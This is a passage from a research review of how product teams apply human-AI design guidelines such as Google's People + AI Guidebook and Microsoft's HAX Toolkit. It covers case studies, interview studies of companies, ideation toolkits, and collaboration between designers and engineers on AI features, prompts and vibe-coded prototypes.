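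Timing was another limit, because most participants discovered problems during testing or after launch, when few people adopted the feature, users did not trust it or error reports came in. A UX researcher on a speech recognition team said that the team learned most during internal beta testing, when the feature was already live and changes were slow and expensive. Problems sometimes arose even when teams knew the advice. A design manager recalled launching image classification features without good ways for users to give feedback, and said that the team had to see the effect on real people before it could put the principles into practice. The Guidebook had taken the team "from nowhere to somewhere", but the controls still needed work.

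Even a team that knows the advice in time may decide it can wait. When a UX researcher on a recommender system proposed adding explanations, colleagues asked what priority they had and whether they belonged in the minimum viable product, the smallest version worth releasing. The designers won the argument by sketching a few explanations and testing them with users. Following the guideline therefore required a user study before anyone had built the feature. A designer without the time or budget for one would have had a weaker case.

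Participants' main criticism was that the Guidebook helped them improve an idea they already had but gave them little help in finding a good one. Its opening chapter deals with users' needs, but it is most useful to a team that already has a proposal and can ask whether users need it and whether AI suits it. One product manager described an earlier step, at which product managers "don't even know how to ask a data scientist" whether machine learning could solve a problem. Guidebook workshops also start with a challenge already chosen by the facilitator and key team members, according to Google PAIR's *Guidebook Workshop Facilitator Guide*.

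A few participants had filled the gap themselves by listing what AI can do. One designer worked with data scientists on four "AI pillars" (discovery, recommendation, prediction and automation), each with examples of its value to customers. A UX researcher who made a similar list said that previously only the machine learning team had understood what the technology could do. The researcher said designers and product managers could now brainstorm features for one capability at a time.

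Several participants also departed from the usual order of user-centred design, which starts with people's problems and then looks for a solution. They started with both users' needs and the available models or data, and looked for a match. One reason was that asking users where they wanted machine intelligence had produced little of use. Researchers have since developed more formal aids for this stage, including a worksheet in *Sketching AI Concepts with Capabilities and Examples* and a toolkit in *Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit to Support Reflective Juxtaposition* (2026).

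### The search team that measured the wrong wait

Six participants recalled failed or cancelled projects and thought they should have spent more time defining the problem. A product manager who worked on search described a data science team whose task was to predict the "time to last result", the moment when a search has loaded every relevant result and can stop. User research then showed that people cared only about the first three results, not whether others were still loading.

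A hypothetical example shows why a better model could not have rescued the project. Suppose the first three results appear after 1 second and the last relevant one after 8 seconds, and that without a prediction the search runs for 12 seconds to be safe. A perfect model would stop the search at 8 seconds, saving 4 seconds. But a user who wants only the first three results would start reading them after 1 second and not notice how long the rest of the search took.

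The model's mistakes would hardly matter either. If it stopped the search after 5 seconds, it would lose only the results from the next 3 seconds, which the user was not going to look at, and if it stopped after 11 seconds, the user would not notice the delay. Both points assume that late results do not displace any of the top three. A team that weighs false positives against false negatives, as the Guidebook advises, should be suspicious when neither error harms anyone, because the correct predictions probably don't help anyone either. The company might still save some computing time, but that goal needs its own measure. A better measure for these users would be how quickly the first three results appear, or how often they contain what the person was looking for.

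The team could have followed all the advice on explanations, confidence and corrections and still built something that nobody needed. User research exposed the mistake after the data scientists had already started optimising for the metric. The product manager now used the Guidebook to make sure that machine learning was "solving an actual people problem", and said that much of what people released earlier did not work because nobody had thought about this. The story relies on one person's memory, and Yildirim and colleagues do not report how much effort the team had wasted or what it did next.

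### Google's case studies

Google's case studies give more detail about individual products than the interviews do, and they are more positive. Companies choose which case studies to publish and rarely include products they cancelled. In July 2026 Google PAIR still listed only the same five, although it says it adds new ones "on a rolling basis".

Google Flights is the clearest example of the Guidebook's advice in a finished product. The team wrote in May 2020 that it had turned first to the *Explainability + Trust* chapter. Its engineers had built a model that classified fares as high, typical or low, and the team also had a prediction of how the fare might change. It had to decide how much of this to tell travellers.

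At first the designers told users nearly everything, for example that a fare had a 75% chance of rising by $17 within five days. When users saw that a fare was 85% likely to rise, some wrongly concluded that it had a 15% chance of falling eventually, and they liked those odds. Others ignored the probability and considered whether they could afford to lose $50 by waiting. The team also tried hiding the calculations behind a simple recommendation to book today, but users distrusted it because it seemed like a sales pitch.

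The team eventually replaced the percentages with phrases such as "likely to go up", and showed a prediction only when the model was at least 90% confident. It also added a graph of past prices and a note on where the data came from. The feature did well in usability tests and launched in August 2019. In a US trial, Google guaranteed some fares and paid travellers the difference if the price fell after they booked, so Google bore the cost of a wrong prediction instead of the traveller.

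The Guidebook gave the Flights team a set of options, and the team used tests with users to decide which ones to reject, as Google intends. It is less clear that the Guidebook caused the result. It came out about three months before the launch, so the team may have started work before then or seen a draft. Google's product teams had also contributed to the Guidebook, so their products may have partly shaped its guidelines.

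The Google Photos case follows the advice on control. *A Snapshot of AI powered Reminiscing in Google Photos* describes an early feature that brought back photos taken on the same day in previous years. Some people found the photos unwelcome because they showed a former partner or someone who had died. Better recognition would not have solved this. Western funerals and weddings can look alike to a model, since both have rows of people in dark suits, and even a correct label cannot predict how someone will feel about the picture. Google Photos therefore let users hide a particular face, and later a date or range of dates. The team also used plain rules to remove screenshots, since it saw no need for AI there. These choices agree with the Guidebook, but the team learned about some of the distress from a feature already in use, much as the interview participants learned about their problems.

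BenchSci, the biomedical startup, is weaker evidence of uptake. Google's *Jeremy's Story* presents the company as an example of design for user trust and directs readers to the Guidebook. BenchSci's own account of the work that attracted Google's attention describes interviewing scientists, giving them prototypes to try, consulting employees who used to work in laboratories and studying how customers use the product. It calls this user-centred design and never mentions the Guidebook. The company may have read the Guidebook, but everything in its account is standard practice that a good design team could have followed before the Guidebook was published in 2019.

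Members of PAIR have also presented their work with product teams in person. In *Designing Human-Centered AI Products*, Dang and Fisher told a conference audience how a Google team had used the Guidebook to design a new AI feature. Such talks confirm that teams inside Google consult the Guidebook. But the talks come from its publisher, and an audience that wants to learn the method is unlikely to hear much about teams that tried it without success.

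### Microsoft's toolkit in use

Nobody appears to have repeated the Guidebook interviews since 2023, or to have published a similar independent study of teams that use Microsoft's guidelines. What is known about those teams comes largely from Microsoft and dates from around 2021, when it combined its 18 guidelines with other aids in the HAX (Human-AI eXperience) Toolkit.

Microsoft's *The HAX Toolkit story* reports that when teams began to apply the guidelines, they struggled to choose among the several solutions each one allowed for their product. They often noticed problems late in development, when changes cost more. The guidelines also affected which data to collect and how to train the model, so a team saved money if all its disciplines planned for them together early. These difficulties closely resemble those in the Guidebook interviews, but they arose at another company with a much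 shorter document, so the Guidebook's length or format is unlikely to be the main cause.

Microsoft responded with more tools. It developed the Workbook with more than 40 practitioners in various roles. It also collected design patterns from hundreds of examples in existing products to help with choosing a solution. Twelve UX practitioners contributed to the Playbook, which generates likely failures of a planned feature so that designers can prepare for them. For a voice search feature, these would include background noise and transcription errors.

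Microsoft's announcement, *New toolkit aims to help teams create responsible human-AI experiences*, quotes data scientists, the group missing from the Guidebook study. Priscila Angulo Lopez, a senior data scientist at Microsoft, said that the Workbook session was the only one in which all the disciplines met to discuss the model. That conversation was enough for the team to realise that a solution already in place would not solve the user's problem. The search team had made the same kind of mistake. Justin Wagle, who managed data scientists at Microsoft, tried the Workbook on a feature of a family safety app and then made it part of every project on the team.

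The announcement has one example from outside the company. Julie Stanford, a university lecturer and a principal at a design firm, found that users of a client's product expected it to learn from its mistakes, which it could not do. Stanford used Microsoft's first two guidelines, on making clear what a system can do and how well it does it, to explain the problem to the client.

Microsoft picked these people to help launch its toolkit, so their experience shows what the tools can do for a willing team and may be far from typical. The toolkit's 33 design patterns covered only eight of the 18 guidelines, so a team that wanted to follow one of the other ten had to devise its own solution. The Workbook also did not help teams find an idea. Mihaela Vorvoreanu, one of the project's two leaders, said it was for teams that "have an idea about a feature or product but have not defined it completely".

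## Deciding what to build without the users

Teams usually decide what to build before anyone opens a design guideline, and that decision limits what the guideline can change. Wording error messages as Google advises won't fix a chatbot built for the wrong task. The Guidebook's users asked for help at the earlier stage of deciding what to build. Studies of other companies suggest that the people who will use the product rarely take part at this stage.

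### Twelve companies in Finland

In *Human-Centered AI Design in Reality*, Hartikainen, Väänänen and colleagues (2022) looked at the early stages of development in 12 Finnish companies that build AI applications. They interviewed one person from each company for 29 to 74 minutes. Most of the interviewees were developers, project managers, consultants or chief executives. Ten of the companies had fewer than 250 employees, and on average the companies had worked with AI for two and a half years. Their products included customer service chatbots, sensors for public spaces and industrial lighting.

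Eleven of the 12 companies said users' needs were the basis of the whole design, yet 11 left users out of early testing. In nine, the technical team worked out what users needed, and only three involved UX designers in this. Ten kept their AI and UX teams apart, so UX practitioners usually started work once the model was running. Two companies watched users work and discussed their needs with them. Hartikainen and colleagues call the general approach "more user-concerning than user-including".

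The interviewees probably meant what they said about users. Eight of them said they would not use AI unless it was the best solution to the problem, which is also Google's advice. But most of them had no way to find out whether their beliefs about users were correct.

Developers also relied on those beliefs to decide questions that design guidelines cover. Microsoft's first two guidelines, for example, are to make clear what a system can do and how well it can do it. But in five companies, developers deliberately hid the AI from users in many situations, and several interviewees argued that users don't care how a system works as long as it works. That may be true of some users, but many of these companies decided how much to explain based on the developers' own opinions.

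Hartikainen and colleagues concluded that the companies had not used existing aids for human-centred AI, such as those from Google and Microsoft. However, the interview themes they list do not include guidelines, so they may have concluded this only because no interviewee mentioned any.

The sample is small, and the researchers chose mostly small companies because they wanted to study teams that could shape their own way of working. They expected larger companies to do better. But their invitation said the interview would cover human-centred practices, which may have put off companies that had none.

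### The client in place of the user

The companies usually worked for other organisations that wanted to add AI to a product or service. One person typically represented the client, while the eventual users were the client's employees or customers. Ten interviewees said this person strongly influenced the project. The client brought the problem and chose among the developers' suggestions, and the developers judged test results against the client's expectations and metrics. Six companies learned about users mainly by talking to the client. When asked about the user, three interviewees talked about the client instead.

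Clients often knew little about AI. Nine interviewees mentioned difficulty communicating with them, partly because some clients expected a chatbot as capable as Siri or got their ideas from science fiction. A UX designer said that clients often imagined the developers had "a magic jar labelled 'AI'" that they only needed to open. Developers knew what a model could do and users knew what they needed, but the clients who made the decisions might not know either.

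Even a well-informed client can want something different from the user. Suppose a shop buys a chatbot so that its staff have fewer enquiries to answer. Of 1,000 customers who write to it, 700 never reach a member of staff. The developers have done what the shop asked, and the shop records a success rate of 70%. But if 250 of those 700 gave up without an answer, the chatbot solved the problem for only 450 customers, or 45%.

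The client is a better substitute for users when the two roles are close, for example when a warehouse manager orders a planning tool and will use it every day. A client that has studied its own customers can also pass on what it knows. Developers still need to find out which kind of client they have, but five interviewees considered the client's involvement enough on its own.

### Why developers leave users out

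The interviewees' main reason for not involving users was a lack of resources. A week of user research is expensive for a small company working to an agreed budget, and the developer may need the client's permission to approach its staff or customers. But watching a few people work costs much less than building a model, and two of the 12 companies managed to do it. Skipping this step can waste work on a model, as happened to the search team that measured the wrong waiting time.

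In four companies, staff worked out users' needs among themselves because they understood AI and what it could do, and one interviewee admitted to guessing. Knowing about AI helps a team judge which needs the technology could meet, but doesn't help it find out what people need.

A management consultant at one of the two large companies argued more convincingly that it was "pretty pointless" to ask users what kind of chatbot they would like while nobody knew whether it was technically possible. A data scientist in the same study pointed out that AI projects often end because the data turn out to be inadequate. When that happens, users who have described their ideal chatbot will be disappointed.

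This is a good reason not to ask users for a list of features, but a much weaker reason not to ask what they find difficult in their work, since the answer doesn't depend on what a model can do. If a team waits to ask until it knows that the model works, it has already chosen the problem without users. Five of the companies made quick prototypes, visualisations or simulated examples for early testing, and they could have shown these to a few users as well.

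A few interviewees preferred to learn about users from data. Records of past use are valuable because people often misremember what they did. But these records contain nothing about people who never tried the product, and they seldom show why someone stopped using it. Two interviewees thought machine learning was inherently human-centred because it adapts to each user. However, it adapts only within the task its developers chose, so a chatbot may learn a customer's way of writing when the customer would prefer to speak to a person.

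### Users who arrive late

Three years later, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) compared what companies do with what published guidance recommends in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*. Stakeholders are everyone with an interest in a system, including people who never use it but are affected by it, such as job applicants whose CVs it ranks. The researchers analysed 56 documents from 29 organisations, such as the United Nations, the OECD and Amnesty International, then surveyed 130 AI practitioners and interviewed ten of them. They excluded companies' own guidance, so their comparison concerns responsible AI guidance, not design guidelines such as Google's.

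Practitioners involved stakeholders for different reasons than the guidance recommended. Of the 29 organisations, 26 recommended involving stakeholders to give them more power over what companies build, and 22 to anticipate risks. Among the practitioners, 58% involved people to understand their needs and 48% to make the product easier to use. Only 11% did so to give a say to those the system would affect.

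The survey also shows which groups took part. The table gives numbers of practitioners, worked out from the published percentages.

| Group | Expected the system to affect this group | Of these, involved the group | Of the others, involved the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical end-users | 97 | 60 (62%) | 15 of 33 (45%) |
| Affected people who do not use the system | 42 | 6 (14%) | 8 of 88 (9%) |
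| The general public | 37 | 3 (8%) | 2 of 93 (2%) |

Kallina and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the last two columns for any group, and concluded that whether a system affected people did not influence whether they took part. The numbers are too small to support that conclusion. Only five practitioners involved the general public, so the test could have missed a large difference. The low figures in the third column are more informative. Of the 37 practitioners who expected their system to affect the public, 34 had not involved the public.

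End-users were involved much more often, by 58% of all practitioners. This is compatible with the Finnish study, because Hartikainen and colleagues asked about early development, whereas Kallina and colleagues asked about involvement at any stage. The most common methods were testing prototypes (42%) and testing usability (41%), which are possible only once there is something to test. Eight of the ten interviewees said that most involvement of people outside the company came late, when the product's purpose and main features were already fixed. By then, users can influence details such as where a button goes, but they have little chance to question whether the product should exist.

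None of the ten interviewees had worked out a system's objective with its users. Nearly all said the objective came from management, either their own or a customer organisation's, and many found the process unclear. Three did use outsiders' views to check whether an objective was worth pursuing. Google's Guidebook opens with a chapter on whether AI suits the problem, but a team that cannot change its assignment can do little with the answer.

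UX researchers also had little influence over whom to involve. Only 9% of respondents named them among those who decided, compared with 44% for the development team and 35% each for senior executives and the legal team.

The percentages are rough. Of the 130 respondents, 99 came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. It had no filter for AI practitioners, so the researchers relied on related skills and screening questions. A quarter of the respondents had less than a year's experience with AI systems. All respondents knew the survey's subject before they started, so the usual bias towards interested volunteers applies. But the interviewees' employers ranged from fewer than 25 employees to more than 25,000, and people at large companies also described objectives that came from above. The Finnish pattern is therefore unlikely to be limited to small companies.

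### Starting from what AI can do

One way to address the consultant's objection is to tell everyone what AI can do before asking what they want. Some of the Guidebook's users had made lists for this purpose, but only their own teams had access to them. Yildirim, Oh and colleagues (2023) created a public version over four years, described in *Creating Design Resources to Scaffold the Ideation of AI Concepts*. Yildirim also led the Guidebook interviews.

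They collected 40 AI features common in commercial products, from spam filters to crop monitoring, and sorted what these features do into eight capabilities: estimate, forecast, compare, detect, identify, discover, generate and act. They described each specific capability by an action, an inference and the data it requires, as in "detect a face in an image". Designers can use this description without knowing how a neural network works, and it reminds them that the feature needs images.

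In a pilot study, ten students of human-computer interaction thought up AI features for two services, ride-hailing and holiday rental. They worked on one service without the list, then on the other with it. With the list, they considered a wider range of capabilities, but their ideas were no easier to build. For example, several wanted to predict cancellations by riders or travellers, which are too uncertain to forecast well. Because the students always worked without the list first, practice could explain some of the added variety.

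Yildirim and colleagues then noticed that most of the students' ideas would be worthless unless the model was nearly perfect. They went back to their 40 examples and rated how accurate each had to be for people to find it useful. In 25 cases, moderate performance, which they put at under 90%, was enough. A step counter can miss some steps and still show whether someone walked more today than yesterday, whereas a phone that unlocks for the wrong face is useless. Models have improved considerably since 2023, so a team today would have to reassess what they can do, but how accurate a feature must be to help its users depends much less on the model.

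The researchers tested this idea in two workshops on intensive care, each with 15 to 17 participants, including doctors, nurses and data scientists. The first followed the usual user-centred method, in which clinicians described problems in their work and the group looked for AI solutions. Almost none of the ideas were easy to build, and only about half seemed useful. One idea was to predict the right dose of sedative for a patient on a ventilator, which is difficult even for specialists and dangerous to get wrong.

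The second workshop started with non-medical examples of imperfect AI that people find useful. The clinicians then looked for similar opportunities on their ward, and the facilitators challenged ideas that needed a near-perfect model. This time the group found several ideas that were valuable and fairly easy to build. One doctor recalled that Amazon moves goods closer to customers before they order them, and the group proposed predicting which medicines the ward would need the next day. If the prediction missed one, staff would order it from the pharmacy as they already did.

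Clinicians, the future users, attended both workshops, so their presence alone did not produce practical ideas. This partly supports the consultant in the Finnish study, because users who are asked for solutions without knowing what is feasible tend to suggest things that nobody can build. But the remedy was to bring them together with data scientists and show them good examples, and it was the clinicians who recognised where the examples applied.

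The comparison has weaknesses. The same team had already spent one session on the problem before the second workshop, and it rated its own ideas. The researchers changed the starting point and pushed back on difficult suggestions, so it is unclear which made the difference. They did not report building any of the ideas. They have since published the material as the *AI Brainstorming Kit*, which any company can download for its own workshops.

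### Choosing an idea and considering its harms

To help teams choose what to build, Jung, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Making the Right Thing*, designed a structured way for people from different disciplines to compare 10 to 20 ideas in no more than two hours. Participants weighed each idea's benefits against four risks: that the team could not build it, that it would cost more than it earned, that users would reject it, and that it would cause harm. Professionals who tried the method were open to discussing ethical risks this early, and they agreed on ideas with low risk and high benefit.

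The same professionals said they did not often brainstorm new products or services, which left Jung and colleagues wondering who does. Kallina and colleagues' interviews suggest that management often does. If so, a better method for product teams will have little effect unless managers also use it or let the team reconsider the objective management has set.

*Creating Design Resources* lists what AI can do but leaves out its potential harms. *Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit to Support Reflective Juxtaposition* describes a toolkit that covers both. The toolkit combines a capability library, adapted from the *AI Brainstorming Kit*, with 24 cards on values such as autonomy and the harms that can threaten them. Thirty designers tried a first version on a separate website. They valued the content but found it inconvenient to leave their usual software, and the site gave them little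 help in working together. The researchers therefore rebuilt the toolkit inside FigJam, an online whiteboard that many designers already use. Twelve designers who used this version said it helped them think about values and anticipate harms. Neither test followed an idea through to a product. The Guidebook may be inconvenient for the same reason as the first version, since it is also a separate site that designers have to remember to open.

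### Asking an AI model about the users

Designers increasingly use generative AI to develop ideas. In *How Designers Envision Value-Oriented AI Design Concepts with Generative AI*, Sinlapanuntakul, Dangol and colleagues (2026) gave 18 designers 20 minutes to sketch an AI product to support designers' work. Each designer first picked one of ten values, such as privacy, creativity or trust, to guide the design. They could use any AI tool they already knew, and the researchers interviewed them afterwards.

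Most participants chose efficiency. During the task, 13 of the 18 accepted the AI tool's suggestions too early because they seemed credible, with technical terms and an apparent fit with the chosen value. Some realised later that they had explored few alternatives. Those who deliberately slowed down and returned to the suggestions were more likely to notice gaps and risks.

The designers were also better at recognising possible harms than at describing what success would look like. One felt that the AI tool's suggestions created "the appearance of choice without real agency" but could not explain exactly why. They still missed some problems, as when a participant who had chosen autonomy sketched a system that checks designers' work against company standards, with no visible way to overrule it. Google and Microsoft both recommend user control, so a guideline might have helped here, although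 a 20-minute sketch leaves out much that a finished product would include.

The study had no comparison group working without AI, so it can't show that the tools made the ideas worse. The participants also picked their value before they started the task, so the task didn't cause their preference for efficiency. Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues suggest that it may have come from earlier experience with such tools. Only four of the 18 participants had designed AI products professionally.

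One participant, a product design consultant, asked the AI tool which problems designers face. The consultant did not know where its answer came from and said afterwards, "I guess I didn't really question it." Because the consultant was designing for other designers, they could have drawn on personal experience or asked a colleague. A team designing for nurses or warehouse workers would have less experience to check the answer against. Asking the model is also quicker and cheaper than arranging to meet those workers.

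## Designers and engineers who work apart

Once a company has decided what to build, it usually splits the work by separation of concerns, with designers specifying the interface and engineers building the system behind it. This suits ordinary software but suits AI products less well, because many of the choices that affect users concern the model and its training data, which designers may never see. Ten of the 12 Finnish companies kept their AI and UX teams apart.

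### Why companies divide the work

Nobody knows enough to build a large program alone, so teams split it into parts and agree on how the parts connect. The people working on each part otherwise keep its details to themselves. An engineer can then replace a database without consulting the designer, and the designer can rearrange a menu without learning about databases. The user interface is a natural place to divide the work between designers and engineers because both can read a drawing of a screen.

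*In Human-Centered AI, the Boundaries Between UX and Software Roles Are Evolving* (2022), an article from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, uses the example of unlocking a phone. With a passcode, the user swipes, a keypad appears, the user types the code and the phone checks it. A designer can specify every step, and an engineer can build them all without asking a question. With face recognition, success also depends on whose faces were in the training data and how the developers trained the model. A specification that covers only the screen therefore leaves out most of what decides whether the phone opens. According to the article, engineers often regard the training data as someone else's responsibility too.

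### What 249 guidelines require

Subramonyam, Im and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Guidelines in Practice*, first examined what kind of teamwork the published guidelines call for. They collected 280 guidelines from Microsoft, Google, Apple, the consultancy Deloitte and a practitioner's "cheat-sheet", and had 249 left after removing or merging similar ones. Hariharan Subramonyam, a former software engineer, stuck each guideline on a wall and grouped them by subject. The result was a model with four components:

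- Users' mental models, with 89 guidelines: how people do the task now, what they expect of the AI, and which kind of interaction suits the situation.
- The user interface, with 65: what goes in and comes out, explanations, feedback, and what happens after a failure.
- The AI model, with 61: designing it around the way people make the decision, and measuring its performance by what matters to them.
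- Training data, with 34: where the data come from, whether they represent the users, and whether the labels make sense to people.

The other three components depend on the first, because a team needs to know what users expect before it can choose data, train a model or design an interface. Only about a quarter of the guidelines concern the interface, the one component that designers control when they work apart from engineers. Designers can't follow all of these guidelines alone. To help users recover from a failure, for example, a designer needs to know how the model fails.

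Subramonyam and colleagues concluded that the guidelines cover what a team should do but not how designers and engineers should do it together. They cite the three large companies' 2019 editions, which predate Google's workshop kit and Microsoft's Workbook. Those two tools came out around 2021 and are meant to get the disciplines working together.

The counts depend on how the researchers sorted guidelines that fit two categories. In this analysis, 95 of the 249 guidelines (38%) concern the model or its data, compared with about 16% in the earlier count by Wright and colleagues.

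### A to-do list that reads email

Subramonyam and colleagues use a to-do list app to illustrate the problem. For an ordinary app, a designer asks students, teachers and IT staff how they keep track of tasks, tries several layouts, and writes a specification that covers everything down to the maximum length of a task description. Engineers then build the app.

If the app reads the user's email and creates the tasks itself, there are more decisions to make. The paper lists them, and the table adds what each profession might contribute.

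| Decision | What a designer can find out | What an engineer can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Which emails to train on | Who will use the app, and how differently they phrase requests | How many examples the model needs, and what the available data contain |
| What counts as a task | Whether users want "we must have lunch sometime" on their list | Whether people label such cases consistently enough for a model to learn from |
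| Whether to add a task or only suggest it | How much a false or missing task bothers users | How often the model is wrong at each level of confidence |
| What follows a mistake | Which errors users will bother to correct | What a correction can change, and how soon |

The third decision shows why designers and engineers can't just take turns. Suppose ten of a user's emails each day contain a task. If the app acts whenever the model is at least 50% confident, it finds nine of the tasks but also flags six that don't exist. If it acts only at 90% confidence or above, it finds six and flags one that doesn't exist. The higher threshold may be better for an app that adds tasks automatically, because six false entries a day would soon make the list useless. The lower one may be better for an app that only suggests tasks, since the user can dismiss six bad suggestions with six taps and misses only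 one task instead of four. The right threshold depends on the interface, which in turn depends on how often the model is wrong, so whoever finishes a specification first has to guess the other half.

If the designer goes first, the specification might show every task with a title, a person and a deadline. The engineers then discover that the model can turn "by Friday" into a date but not "before the board meeting". The design doesn't show a task without a deadline, so they have the model guess one, and the guess looks as certain on the screen as a real date.

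If the engineers go first, they might train the model on their own colleagues' email, because they already have it, and deliver a model with three labels, "request", "commitment" and "information". Their colleagues write short messages with one request each, but a parent writing to a teacher may put the request in the third paragraph, after an apology. When teachers try the app, the designer learns that the model misses such requests. Fixing this then requires new data and another round of training.

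### What practitioners said about the divide

For the second part of their research, Subramonyam and colleagues interviewed 21 people at 14 organisations, which ranged from under 100 employees to over 100,000. The interviewees were seven AI engineers, six UX practitioners, five data or research scientists and three managers, so this study adds the technical perspective that the Guidebook interviews lacked. Each interview took about an hour and covered an AI product the person had helped make.

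Several accounts describe failures like those in the imaginary to-do list example. In one company, the AI team developed a detailed scheme for tagging media content and asked a designer to fit it into a voice assistant. The designer found that the categories meant little to users, and fixing this took a lot of rework and retraining. An engineer elsewhere described receiving a very detailed design document and thinking, "Stop trying to do my job for me." The designers had specified behaviour in a form that did not match how anyone would build such a system.

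Engineers also described collecting data from whoever was nearest. One team began with its own members, moved on to colleagues on other projects, and looked for outside partners only if the model worked and still needed more data. This is quick and avoids a long review before anyone knows whether the idea is feasible, but data from the people least like the engineers is collected last. Some engineers also removed outliers to improve the model's performance, though an outlier in a small data set may be an everyday message for some users. At another company, the designers had to invite themselves to the sessions where experts labelled the data.

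A research scientist said that designers, for their part, sometimes failed to automate things the model could do well and at other times expected far too much of it, particularly when it seemed human.

Poor communication doesn't explain all of these problems. One engineer said that designers complained of joining too late but were busy with other work when asked earlier. A manager pointed out that research on basic capabilities is always under way, and thought it absurd to tell researchers to stop until someone had found a human need. That argument justifies starting the research without users, but not finalising the labels and the data before users have seen them.

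### Leaky abstractions

Some teams had found ways round the divide, using what Subramonyam and colleagues call "leaky abstractions". An abstraction is a simplified view that hides detail, such as a drawing of a screen or a list of what a model can return. Engineers normally treat it as a fault if the hidden detail leaks out, but these teams deliberately shared improvised documents and prototypes that showed other professions details they would usually keep to themselves. Subramonyam and colleagues illustrate 22 kinds, ten from designers and twelve from engineers. The last column of the table applies them to the to-do list.

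| Who shares | Purpose | Kinds found | In the to-do list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designers | Show what the data should contain | Rules for labelling, patterns in users' speech, survey answers and user groups | A page of rules on what teachers count as a task |
| Designers | Show how the AI should behave | Storyboards, usage logs, hand-labelled examples, mock-ups of outputs | Fifty emails in which the recipients marked the tasks |
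| Designers | Pass on users' reactions | Videos of tests, direct comments, an invitation to attend | A recording of a teacher deleting false tasks |
| Engineers | Show what the data are like | Descriptions of the data set, raw files, notebooks with ready-made queries | A query that lists emails without a date |
| Engineers | Show how the model behaves | Notes on screen drawings, spreadsheets of raw outputs, performance dashboards, demonstrations | A spreadsheet of 200 emails with the tasks the model found |
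| Engineers | Let others judge the model | Lists of rules and assumptions, adjustable settings, bare prototypes, pictures of the model's logic | A slider for the level of confidence |

A finished specification doesn't show designers and engineers where a model makes mistakes, but examples of its output do. For instance, a spreadsheet of the model's output for 200 emails lets a designer see that it leaves out deadlines before drawing a screen that depends on them.

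One team's designer asked for a model that would recognise ten facial expressions. The engineers built a rough version without the product's interface, a practice they called "grayboxing". They found that seven of the expressions worked, three were very hard to get right, and two that were not on the list also worked well. The designer could then drop the three and add the two. If the list had been a fixed specification, the engineers might have spent months on the three difficult expressions, or shipped them working poorly.

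In another team, a designer wanted to test explanations for food recommendations before anyone had built the feature. The designer gathered data from real users, and a data scientist ran the data through the model and wrote down the equations, including how much weight each factor had. The designer then showed users explanations that reflected what the model had done. If the explanations had been invented, users might have liked ones that the finished product could never produce.

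### Settling the details late

Subramonyam and colleagues also describe a process in which designers and engineers each begin with a rough specification, with only a few definite points, and show each other the details behind it. They build and test a prototype that combines a working piece of the model with a piece of the interface, then revise both. As more points become definite, they need to exchange fewer details, and they complete the specification only at the end. In the Stanford HAI article, Subramonyam compares this to two people cutting neighbouring pieces of a jigsaw and adjusting them until they fit.

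For the to-do list, the designer might start with a sketch of a suggestion box and the fifty marked emails, and the engineer might start with an existing model whose confidence level isn't fixed yet. They would run the model on the emails, look at the errors together, and find out which ones users forgive. They would wait until then to decide whether the app should add tasks or suggest them.

All this takes time. One engineer built 20 prototypes, one for each algorithm under test, and every week the team compared the latest with the best so far. Designers have to learn enough about probability and confidence scores to understand what the engineers give them. People who try an unfinished prototype tend to comment on the missing graphics, so someone has to explain which parts to ignore. Recordings and raw user data raise privacy questions that a summary avoids. Documents invented for one problem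 may be of no use on the next project. Subramonyam and colleagues therefore recommend sharing only the details needed for a joint decision and otherwise keeping concerns separate. For example, the maximum length of a task description can stay in an ordinary specification.

The evidence against early specification is stronger than the evidence for late specification. The interviews contain specific examples of expensive rework, but the paper attributes the better method to "successful teams" without measuring success or comparing products made in the two ways. Teams with skilled, friendly staff and generous schedules may share more details and also make better products, even if sharing details does not improve the products. Non-disclosure agreements also prevented some interviewees from showing the documents they described. The findings are good evidence that leaky abstractions exist and solve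 particular problems, but not that adopting them will lead to a better product.

### Three professions and one prompt

The 2022 interviews were mostly about models that a company had trained for one task. With a large language model, anyone who can write can try to get new behaviour by writing a prompt, an instruction in ordinary language. For *Prompt-based Prototyping with Large Language Models* (2022), Jiang, Toh and Donsbach interviewed eleven practitioners during a three-week project and a workshop. They reported that prompts let a substantially wider range of people prototype with machine learning.

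*Content-Centric Prototyping of Generative AI Applications* (Subramonyam, Dieber and colleagues, 2024) describes 13 sessions, held between June and August 2023, in which a designer, an engineer and a product manager worked together. Each team had a little over an hour to prototype a tool that would write Instagram advertisements for an imaginary agency. The 39 participants were professionals in the United States and India, and none had designed a generative AI product before. A later version of the paper appeared at CHI in 2025 as *Prototyping with Prompts*.

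The three worked on a single text, the prompt, instead of a separate drawing and code. Subramonyam and colleagues divide a prompt into four parts: the input, the instructions, the limits on the output, and worked examples for the model to imitate. For the to-do list, these would be the email, a request to list what the recipient must do, a limit of ten words per task, and a few sample emails with correct task lists. Designers can write all four parts, although some in the study found worked examples hard to grasp.

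Designers and engineers shared a prompt, but they did not know who should write it. At first, each group tended to wait for the other or assumed that prompts were not its job. Product managers usually led the opening discussion. The researchers concluded that sharing the prompt had made it less clear who was responsible for which decision.

The teams also showed how different professions can contribute when they look at the same output. One designer changed the target audience's age in a prompt and suspected that this had no effect on the output. The engineer suggested removing the worked examples in case they were interfering. The designer had noticed a fault that users would care about, and the engineer had an idea for finding its cause. In a divided team, this exchange might have required a bug report and taken a week.

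A prompt can hide details too. In another session, a product manager had asked for at least 100 characters, got 174, and complained that the model had ignored the requirement. The output met the requirement as the manager quoted it, so the instruction may not have expressed what the manager wanted. Teams also wrote their own ideas of tone and audience into prompts. Subramonyam and colleagues warn that these choices often go undocumented and that users can't see them. Without documentation, a colleague who inherits the prompt may not know which phrases matter.

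In an interview with LeadDev, a trade publication, Subramonyam said that teams no longer hand a product's behaviour from one role to the next but negotiate it through prompts. That describes the sessions fairly, but the researchers had put all three professions on one video call and told them to collaborate, which divided companies fail to do. A designer can also write a prompt alone and send it to an engineer as a finished specification.

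### Designers who build working prototypes

Designers can now make coded prototypes as well as write prompts. In "vibe coding", a person describes a program in ordinary language and an AI tool writes the code. In May and June 2025, Li, Hou and colleagues interviewed 22 people who had used such tools, including nine designers and four software engineers (*Vibe Coding in Product Teams*, 2025). Designers said they no longer had to wait for an engineer to code a prototype. One engineer thought that handing work between roles and revising it now took a few days instead of weeks. Engineers spent more time reviewing and connecting code that AI had written.

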